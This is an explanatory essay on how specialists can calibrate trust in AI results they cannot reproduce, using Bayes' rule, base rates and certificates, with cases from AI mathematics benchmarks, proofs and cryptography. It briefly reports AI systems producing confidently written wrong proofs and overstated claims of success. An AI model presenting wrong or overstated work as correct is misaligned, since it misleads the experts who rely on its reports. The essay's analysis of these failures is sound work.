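# How Experts Should Decide How Far to Trust an AI Result They Cannot Reproduce

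## What it means to trust a result one cannot reproduce

Specialists must now decide whether to accept results from artificial intelligence (AI) that they could not have produced themselves and often cannot follow. These include mathematical proofs, recipes for chemical compounds, attacks on ciphers and reports of software faults. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most prominent open question in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code that no person had read through. A day later the maintainers of Lean, the software that checks such code, declared full confidence in the proof in a post on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

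A specialist who meets a result they cannot reproduce has to decide whether to trust it enough to cite it, spend a laboratory's budget on it, or withdraw a cipher because of it. The usual method is to read the work and judge it, but this may fail. Other evidence remains, such as how often claims of this kind turn out right and what happened when somebody tested this one. People often describe that evidence loosely, using "verified", "reproduced" and "trusted" as if they meant the same thing, and this causes a good deal of confusion about AI results.

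### Reproducing, checking, understanding and accepting

Reproducing a result means arriving at it again by one's own means, while checking it means looking for errors in something another party has supplied. According to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day of its release. They checked his proof but did not reproduce his theorem, and most of them were no more able to find the proof themselves than before.

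Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it to a colleague or to say what would fail if one assumption changed. A check need not provide that understanding. Torres (2026) makes this distinction in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, where the checks established that the code proves the statement but left the proof unexplained. Alpöge published no prose account, and the one he had ran to some 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Within two days, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but it reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Understanding may come later. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann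 hypothesis, by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Some philosophers think that a proof without understanding hardly counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and shareable, and that the AI proofs fall short on both counts. This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it is not a reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis is false. A specialist who needs to know whether the theorem holds can fully accept the complaint.

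Accepting a result on someone's word means believing it because of who vouches for it. Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are relying on checks that others ran. People can also accept a result before anyone has checked it. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Kit Yates recalls that in 1993 an audience in Cambridge applauded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and newspapers announced it to the world, before a reviewer found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to repair.

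### Why finding can be hard and checking easy

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone looking for them by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails twenty-two times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, which works equally well no matter who supplied the factors. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra data supplied with a result that makes it easy to check. For larger numbers, the known search methods need enormously more computation, but a computer can still multiply two three-hundred-digit numbers almost instantly.

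Computer scientists still don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has solutions that are easy to find, a question they call P versus NP. But when a result is easy to check, a specialist can judge the work of a more capable AI and be nearly certain of the result without being able to reproduce it.

The width of the gap depends on the field. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) compares fields by who holds the means of checking. In mathematics, anyone who has the statement and the argument can check the proof without permission from whoever produced it. In the experimental sciences, only those with the apparatus and the samples can check a result, and they have to repeat the work to do so. Even in mathematics, a long proof in ordinary prose can occupy referees for months, and checking takes little effort only after someone has put the argument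 into a language that software can read.

A chemist who doubts an AI system's recipe for a new compound must obtain the reagents, run the reaction and identify the product, which may cost about as much as the first attempt. If the reaction fails, it is hard to tell whether the recipe or the chemist's technique is at fault. Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch observed in 1977 that a layman whose laboratory test contradicted established science could rightly assume he had made a mistake. A chemist new to a difficult technique has a milder form of this doubt.

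In security, whether an engineer can confirm an AI system's result by testing depends on the kind of claim. If the system reports a way to break into a program, the engineer can try the attack on a test copy. Testing can't confirm a report that the program has no such weakness, because even a thousand failed attacks don't rule out a successful one that nobody has tried.

### Experts already depend on work they cannot check

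People depended on results they could not reproduce long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that one person, B, is entitled to believe a claim on the authority of another, A, if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons concern A, and in particular whether A has carried out the sustained inquiry that the question requires. Hardwig held that such reasons suffice even when B could never become competent to do the inquiry, cannot assess the evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He thought it absurd to say that rational belief requires holding the evidence oneself. If it did, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence for their beliefs.

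Hardwig then applied the argument to experts themselves. His example was a 1983 physics paper on the production of charmed particles, which had 99 authors. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then made measurements on 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and many of his coauthors would not have known how a given number in their own article came about. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concluded that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the layman's role within his own field.

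Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result in such a case. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community knows it and no member does. He returned to the subject in 1991. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, he stressed then that gathering and analysing evidence is often too slow or expensive for any scientist to do alone.

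The weakest part of the argument is Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are no evidence for the proposition itself. The usual objection, which Miller and Freiman trace in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* to several philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, is that B normally does have indirect evidence, such as agreement among several independent reports or the expert's record of correct predictions. Miller has replied that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that a colleague who hears the announcement cannot tell such a case from a sound one. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, keeps Hardwig's point that experts depend on one another but drops the claim that testimony is no evidence. Almassi's position is better for practical purposes because, if an expert's word is evidence, one can ask how strong it is. Miller's reply is then a reason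 to suspect that it may be weaker than it looks.

Another of Hardwig's conditions is that a chain of people who vouch for one another must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. In the physics paper nobody had all of it, but for each part there was someone who did. For much of Alpöge's proof there may be no such person. The chain ends instead with a mechanical check that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. De Toffoli and Duede likewise consider proof special because in principle one can go back and check it without having to trust anyone, and a machine can check a fully formal proof even if the argument is unintelligible. One then relies on the checking software, but that software is the same for every proof, and many people have examined it. An untested recipe for a compound has no comparable check until somebody tries it in a laboratory.

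The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation in the 2000s, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its outcome deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for anyone to know them all. Mathematicians have faced something close to this since 1976, when a computer worked through thousands of cases to prove that four colours suffice for any map. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that people were very upset at the time and that the theorem is now in textbooks. He added that there are papers with twenty authors that nobody understands as a whole.

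Opacity can lie in how a result was found or in the result itself. The search that led an AI system to the factors 83 and 97 may be wholly opaque, but that doesn't matter because the answer is transparent. Alpöge's proof was itself opaque, but even an opaque proof can be made more readable. Dehaye (2026) recorded in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that Anthropic used its AI model Claude to produce a readable edition, which cut the proof from 17.5 million lines to 478,000 within five days. Opacity is therefore a poor reason to reject a result outright, but it removes one way of catching errors, and something else has to make up for that.

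### What changes when the source is an AI system

Hardwig's B could usually find out something about A. A human author who announces a false theorem loses standing, which gives them a motive for care. An AI system has no career to lose, though the company behind it does have a reputation, as well as a product to sell. This contrast with human authors is easy to overstate. Miller and Freiman report that Hardwig argued in 1991 that institutional penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective, and so cannot explain why scientists are trustworthy.

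A human author can also answer questions. Miller and Freiman cite field research in which scientists judged collaborators partly by cross-examining them about their work. Collas notes that when OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, readers got a narration of the model's reasoning but no co-author they could ask why the argument went one way and not another. An expert can ask a model such questions, but then has to judge its answers too.

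The volume of AI results is a separate difficulty. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, almost all produced from a simple prompt. The number of referees and laboratories cannot grow at that rate. Collas argues that machine checking of formal proofs is the only form of refereeing that scales with machine output, and that the experimental sciences have no equivalent.

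Bad writing used to warn readers of bad mathematics, because a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and stress the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science. Tao also said that AI systems were much better at sounding right than at being right. That comparison is dated, since the article opens with a 2025 trial of OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that current systems far surpass. But style is still an unreliable signal, because a system that errs less often can still write its remaining errors in the same assured prose as its correct results.

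### Calibrated trust

The right amount of trust is calibrated, meaning that a person's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. About nine in ten of the results they are 90% confident in should be correct. For example, a chemist who is 99% confident in recipes that work four times in five trusts them too much. Giving even odds to theorems that have passed a rigorous machine check may feel prudent to a mathematician, but it is probably far too little trust. Experts can score their past judgments to find out whether they tend to trust too much or too little.

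A useful judge must be calibrated and must also tell right claims from wrong ones, which requires evidence about each claim. Suppose that 2% of the claims reaching a journal are right, and an editor assigns every one a probability of 2%. The editor is perfectly calibrated, but these probabilities don't help anyone decide which claims to trust, because right and wrong claims get the same number.

Trusting a system is therefore different from trusting one of its results. Trust in a system is an expectation about its output in general, and it should vary with the task, since a model may be reliable in algebra and unreliable in laboratory procedure. Trust in one result starts from that expectation and then changes with the tests the result has passed. The two can differ greatly. If an unreliable program factors a number, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, and even an excellent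 program will sometimes be wrong. A correct result also doesn't establish much about the system that produced it. Collas makes this point about OpenAI's ten solutions, noting that the announcement did not say how many attempts had been made.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines a starting expectation with the outcome of a test. It requires three numbers. The first is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be right, known before anyone looks at the particular claim. The second is the share of right claims that the test passes. The third is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that the test passes.

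Suppose that 2% of claims are right, and that a reviewer passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The reviewer passes 215 claims, of which 19 are right. As a formula:

P(right, given a pass) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.215 ≈ 0.09

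A claim that this reviewer has passed is right about 9% of the time. The review is still informative, since that is more than four times the starting 2%, and only about one rejected claim in 785 is right. But anyone who reads "passed by a reviewer who recognises 95% of good work" as "95% likely to be right" overestimates that chance by a factor of more than ten.

Few of the accepted claims are right because the reviewer also accepts a fifth of the 980 wrong ones. If the reviewer recognised every right claim and nothing else changed, the share of accepted claims that are right would rise only from 8.8% to 9.3%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 20% to 1% would raise it to 66%. The base rate matters as much. If half of all claims were right to begin with, 83% of those the original reviewer accepted would be right.

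The same calculation in odds shows how much any piece of evidence should change a reviewer's confidence. The starting odds that a claim is right are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A right claim is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (95 divided by 20), so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, giving about 1 to 10. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, and fluent prose from an AI system is now close to that kind of evidence. Fluency may do more harm by raising the reviewer's false acceptance rate. A rate of 20% measured on clumsy human mistakes may not hold for polished ones, and if it rose to 40%, a passed claim would be right less than 5% of the time.

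## Stating the claim and estimating how often such claims fail

A base rate measures how often one kind of claim fails, so a specialist has to identify the claim before looking for one. An announcement of an AI result usually makes five claims: that the statement is true, that the written argument for it is correct, that the result is new, that the AI found it with no more human help than stated, and that it matters. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

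### Five claims in one announcement

Fermat's last theorem was true in 1993, but the argument Wiles first presented for it was flawed. A machine-checked proof can establish a theorem even when the paper published with it contains a mistake. A mathematician who only wants to cite the theorem needs it to be true, but adapting the method to another problem requires an argument that works.

The same division applies outside mathematics, for instance to an AI system's report of a software fault:

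| Claim | Evidence for a theorem | Evidence for a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Any valid proof, in prose or in code | The fault occurs on a test copy |
| The argument is right | Careful readers find no gap in the text | Removing the stated cause removes the fault |
| The result is new | A literature search, and questions to specialists | A search of the maintainers' records |
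| The AI found it, with so much help | Prompts, logs and a count of attempts | The same |
| It matters | Specialists' views of what follows from it | An attacker could reach the fault in normal use |

Outsiders find it especially hard to tell how much humans helped. When OpenAI entered First Proof, a test on research problems, in February 2026, its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. This help doesn't make the proofs less likely to be right, but it weakens the claim that the AI produced them alone. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American in *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) that once people take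 part at all, it becomes very hard to say how much they did and how much the AI did.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 came with their prompts. For the others, readers must rely on the company's statement, reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), that one prompt to one AI agent was usually enough. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most striking, did not come from the standard procedure.

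A result can matter to some people and not to others. Leech and colleagues judge that the quasi-Riemann result would have unprecedented significance if true, but no practical use.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps the standard list of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten that were still open. Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only located solutions already in print, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI faced a backlash that eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* still mentioned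 the following year.

The solutions were correct but not new. All ten could have passed a proof checker if somebody had translated them into Lean, because a checker has no access to a problem's history. To find out whether the solutions were new, Weil needed to search the literature or email Bloom. An "open" label on a list can only mean that whoever keeps the list knows of no solution.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding ten forgotten solutions, and it would have been correct to announce that. Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, praised ChatGPT in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* for finding references that an ordinary search engine misses.

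Novelty also comes in degrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises a range of cases that Terence Tao has described. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Even a specialist can find it hard to judge where a given proof falls in this range.

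The episode is a poor guide to what later models can do. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns a question Erdős posed in 1946, and Bloom signed a paper verifying the result. But the episode is still a good reason to ask separately whether a result is new.

### The error record of OpenAI's October 2026 papers

Once the claim is clear, the specialist needs a reference class, a set of earlier claims similar enough to this one that their failure rate is informative. The largest set of AI results in mathematics is the one OpenAI published on 6 October 2026.

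Reports of its size differ because they count different things. OpenAI published 722 papers and sorted the results into 372 groups, roughly one per problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Quanta Magazine's coverage and a Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果*, give 377, which is the number of results. The reports do not explain why there are five more results than groups, though a group may well contain more than one result. Some later reports give 719 papers because three of the 722 were withdrawn.

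OpenAI withdrew those three papers a day after the release because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at this level. No more papers had been withdrawn by 12 November, when the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reviewed the release. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code by then, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

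Three in 722 is 0.4%. It would be a mistake to conclude that 99.6% of the papers are right, because a paper leaves the collection only after somebody has found a fatal error in it and OpenAI has agreed. Every wrong paper that nobody has read closely still counts as a success. If *e* is the true share of wrong papers and *d* is the share of those that readers have caught so far, then

share withdrawn = *e* × *d*

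The left-hand side is 0.4%, but *d* is unknown. If readers had caught every wrong paper within five weeks, *e* would also be 0.4%. If they had caught one in ten, about 30 papers would be wrong, or 4%, and if they had caught one in fifty, about 150 would be wrong, or 21%. The withdrawals therefore give a minimum error rate, which can only rise as more people read the papers.

The floor also depends on the claim and on which papers are counted. Roughly 400 of the papers had no Lean code, and all three withdrawn papers were among them, so the floor for that group is about 0.8%. If the claim is that the written argument was correct when released, the 14 repaired proofs also count as failures, and the floor for the whole collection rises to 17 in 722, or 2.4%. OpenAI itself warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns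 of Errors*).

A proper estimate would need a random sample. Suppose referees chose 30 of the papers without Lean code at random, read each one thoroughly and found no fatal error. The true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, since if one paper in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include no wrong papers about 4% of the time. This would take a lot of refereeing and give a fairly loose bound, but it would be more informative than any number of withdrawals from papers that readers happened to read.

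### First Proof

First Proof comes closer to such a sample, because its organisers set the problems in advance and count the failures. Eleven mathematicians started it in February 2026 with ten research questions, most of them lemmas (intermediate steps) from their own forthcoming papers. As they explain in *First Proof* (2026), they had already solved the questions but had not published the answers, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. They posted the encrypted answers and gave the public a week to attempt the questions.

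The organisers had tried publicly available chatbots beforehand, and these answered two of the ten. Google got six right, according to Scientific American. OpenAI at first believed that six of its proofs were likely to be correct, but the organisers' commentary and outside analysis persuaded it that one was wrong. So one in six of the answers OpenAI had expressed confidence in failed within a week.

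Claims from the wider public did much worse. Mathematicians told the magazine's reporter that most of the proofs circulating online were nonsense. One preprint, *Lean 4 Formal Verification of 8/10 #1stProof Problems* (2026), offered "complete, rigorous proofs" for eight questions, more than either company managed. Its Lean code assumed deep outside theorems and checked only the deductions from them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits the public with solving three questions in all. The round had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department later reported that the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet.

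The organisers made the next round stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test of four systems between March and June 2026: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models repeatedly and combine their work. Two or three mathematicians refereed each answer. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems right. The four systems submitted 39 answers in total. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left one system's answers out of a later benchmark because each contained so many errors.

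For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Five systems each had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The scores below come from First Proof (2026) and from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

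| System | Main model | Right | Declined | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 | none reported | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | none reported | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | none reported | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | none reported | 10 |

The last column is an upper limit on confident wrong answers, because it may include partial results that a system acknowledged as partial, which also scored zero. Even so, the limit across all five systems is 22, almost as many as the 23 right answers. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, made few mistakes because it declined half the problems. But only three of its five answers were right, so a reader had no more reason to trust one of them than one of GPT-6 Astra's. Five answers are too few to conclude much more.

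Ten problems is also a small sample. If a system gets nine of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed between them. In the second round, at least one system gave a good answer to seven of the ten problems. The survey notes that this is commonly misread as meaning that any given system's answers were right 70% of the time.

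### Failed attempts and selection

First Proof's organisers publish every system's failures, but AI companies seldom publish their own. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gave no count of attempts. It put the cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000, a figure that covers only the problems the model solved. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

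In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems and reported all the results. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Someone who had heard only about the 23 improvements would have formed a much higher opinion of the system.

Failed attempts matter even to a specialist who has only one finished proof to assess, because some of the failures may have got through as successes. OpenAI doesn't usually publish the number of problems it gave its model, but it did for the October results, which came from about 4,000 problems. Suppose that the model wrote up a wrong proof for every problem it failed to solve, and that OpenAI's screening caught 99% of these. The remaining 1% of some 3,665 failures would put about 37 wrong results among the 372, or one in ten. If the model had tried only 400 problems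 to get the same 372 results, the same screening would have let through less than one. These numbers are invented, apart from the 4,000 and the 372, and a model that reports when it can't solve a problem produces fewer wrong proofs to screen. But a specialist who doesn't know how many attempts were made can't tell which of these error rates is closer to the truth.

The share of problems solved, however, doesn't measure how often published solutions are wrong. OpenAI's 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%, but the company claimed a full solution in only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved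 none. The models had to answer in Lean, so they could fail on nearly every problem without anyone accepting a bad proof. GPT-6 Astra got 70% in First Proof, where every problem was known to have a human proof of at most twelve pages.

### Choosing the reference class

Suppose that a mathematician wants to use a theorem from one of OpenAI's October papers that has no Lean code. Several of the records above could supply the starting estimate:

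| Reference class | What counts as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All 722 October papers | Withdrawal by mid-November | at least 0.4% |
| October papers without Lean code | Withdrawal by mid-November | at least 0.8% |
| All 722 October papers | Withdrawal or repair | at least 2.4% |
| ProofCouncil's answers, third First Proof | Referees did not find it correct | 10% |
| OpenAI's six favoured answers, first First Proof | Experts found it wrong | 17% |
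| GPT-6 Astra's answers, third First Proof | Referees did not find it correct | 30% |
| Ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 | Already in the literature | 100% |

The Erdős solutions are relevant only if the mathematician cares about novelty. The failure rates in the other rows still differ greatly. A rate of 2.4% gives starting odds of about 40 to 1 that the argument is right, while 30% gives odds of just over 2 to 1.

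For this paper, 2.4% is probably too low, since it counts only the errors that readers found in the first few days. GPT-6 Astra's 30% is probably too high, because First Proof graded whatever the model produced in one attempt, whereas OpenAI had some 4,000 problems to choose from and published the results it believed. About 10% is a reasonable starting estimate, but it is a guess, so the mathematician should check whether the decision would change at 5% or 20%. If it would, the next step is to look for a stronger check on this paper, since more thought about reference classes won't narrow the range much.

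The third First Proof round gives a reason for caution about choosing the class by the name of the model. ProofCouncil, MerLean and GPT-6 Astra on its own all relied on the same model, but they got nine, four and seven problems right, respectively. The software around the model, the difficulty of the task and the amount of screening before publication all affect the failure rate.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much a starting estimate depends on the class of claims chosen for comparison. Every announced proof of it had failed until November 2026, so Alpöge's proof would have started with almost no chance if classed with those, but close to certainty if classed with theorems that have a complete Lean proof of a well-understood statement. A rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared at about the same time without a Lean version. McBurnett (2026), in *After the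 heroes*, describes how some ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Using the more favourable class risks double counting. Someone who starts from the record of theorems that have passed a Lean check has already used the fact that this one passed. If they then adjust the odds for the pass again, they will be far too confident. The simplest way to avoid this is to choose the reference class from what was known before anybody tested the result, and then update the estimate using the tests.

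## Testing a result directly in cryptography and software security

The better the test, the less the starting estimate matters. If a test rejects every wrong result, anything that passes is right, even if only one in a million claims of that kind is right. Cryptography and software security have several tests that come close to this, because many results in these fields come with a certificate that can be checked directly. A specialist should ask for the certificate before examining the argument or the people behind it.

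### Factoring records

RSA is one of the most widely used methods of encryption. It is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers use a published list of challenge numbers to gauge how large a number people can factor. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored one of these, RSA-260. The previous record had stood since February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a note on the larger factor (Gudipati, 2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a slightly larger number with Claude and posted the factors on a web page, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, as *New RSA number factored* explains. RSA-260 has 260 digits, and RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

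The number 8,051 shows why the method of search doesn't matter to the person checking. Trying the primes in order fails twenty-two times before it reaches 83, but there is a shortcut. The first square above 8,051 is 90², or 8,100, which is too large by 49, and 49 is 7². So

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Readers can partly check Weis's result by hand. His two factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Multiplying the full factors would rule out any wrong pair, but this partial check is weak. About one in 400 random pairs of odd numbers that don't end in 5 would pass it, and a forger could always pass it by choosing numbers with the right endings.

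The product doesn't reveal how anybody found the factors. In a viral post, Lu attributed the factoring of RSA-260 to "good old pencil and paper", which led Hall (2026) to ask what Lu had actually used, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. The Slovak report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

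The method matters to anyone whose data depends on RSA, because a new and much faster way of factoring would endanger keys in use now, which usually have at least 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering of a known method, and extrapolates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, that comes to roughly a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers such keys out of reach for ordinary computers. Both factorisations are beyond doubt, but they don't support a headline announcing that AI has broken RSA.

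### The elliptic-curve seeds

Experts can also use a certificate to answer a historical question. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and protect much of the web's traffic. Anyone can recompute part of each curve from a published starting number, called its seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that gave curves only it could break.

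*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts the usual story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds, that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could remember the exact wording. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the puzzle to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. Claude found the answer in under thirty minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence.

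The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, describes the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). The program passed the current time, in seconds, to the generator and drew bytes in groups of 20. It tried each group as a seed and rejected those that gave no valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the certificate is the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and the position of the seed, which was the 1,842nd group drawn. Anyone who runs the generator from that second gets the seed NIST published. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program, so he did not have to trust Anthropic's code. His listing traces ten published seeds to six clock times in 1997 and 1998.

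The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so allowing 10,000 draws for each second gives some 630 billion candidate seeds. Twenty bytes can take about 1.5 × 10^48 values, so the chance that any candidate equals one published seed by accident is about 4 in 10^37. Even if Claude had tried a billion procedures before finding this one, the chance of matching one seed by accident would still be negligible, and the chance of matching all ten would be smaller still.

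The procedure yields 21 valid seeds up to the last published one in each run, but NIST published only ten of them, and why it skipped the others remains unexplained. Valsorda considered several reasons, including a bug in the original software, and found none that fitted.

This gap doesn't change where the seeds came from, but it does affect the suspicion about the NSA, because somebody may have chosen which seeds to keep. Valsorda calculates an upper limit on that choice. He supposes that the NSA could pick any second in the two years and any of the first sixteen usable candidates after it, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a hidden weakness, but it needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out their technique. The discovery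 doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness, and the evidence for that is still more than 25 years of failed attempts to break them.

### The attack on HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for new digital signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was still under consideration in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The post announced an attack on HAWK that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

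Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A key has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack needs about 2^128 steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces the attacker's work by a factor of about 2^64, or some 18 billion billion, and leaves about that many steps.

The natural way to demonstrate an attack on a signature scheme is to forge a signature. Anyone with the public key can instantly confirm that the signature passes, and the attacker need not reveal the method. But an attack can weaken a scheme badly and still require too much computation to complete. In that case, outsiders can read the argument and run the attack on a version of the scheme with smaller keys.

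Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 2^12 steps on a 20-bit key, 2^17 on a 30-bit key and 2^22 on a 40-bit key. Ten more bits double the work five times, so for a key of *n* bits

steps = 2^(*n*/2 + 2)

which predicts 2^66 steps for a 128-bit key. The prediction can tolerate a small error in the trend. If each bit beyond the fortieth added 0.55 doublings instead of 0.5, the full attack would take about 2^70 steps. That is some twenty times more work, but the key would still be far weaker than its designers intended.

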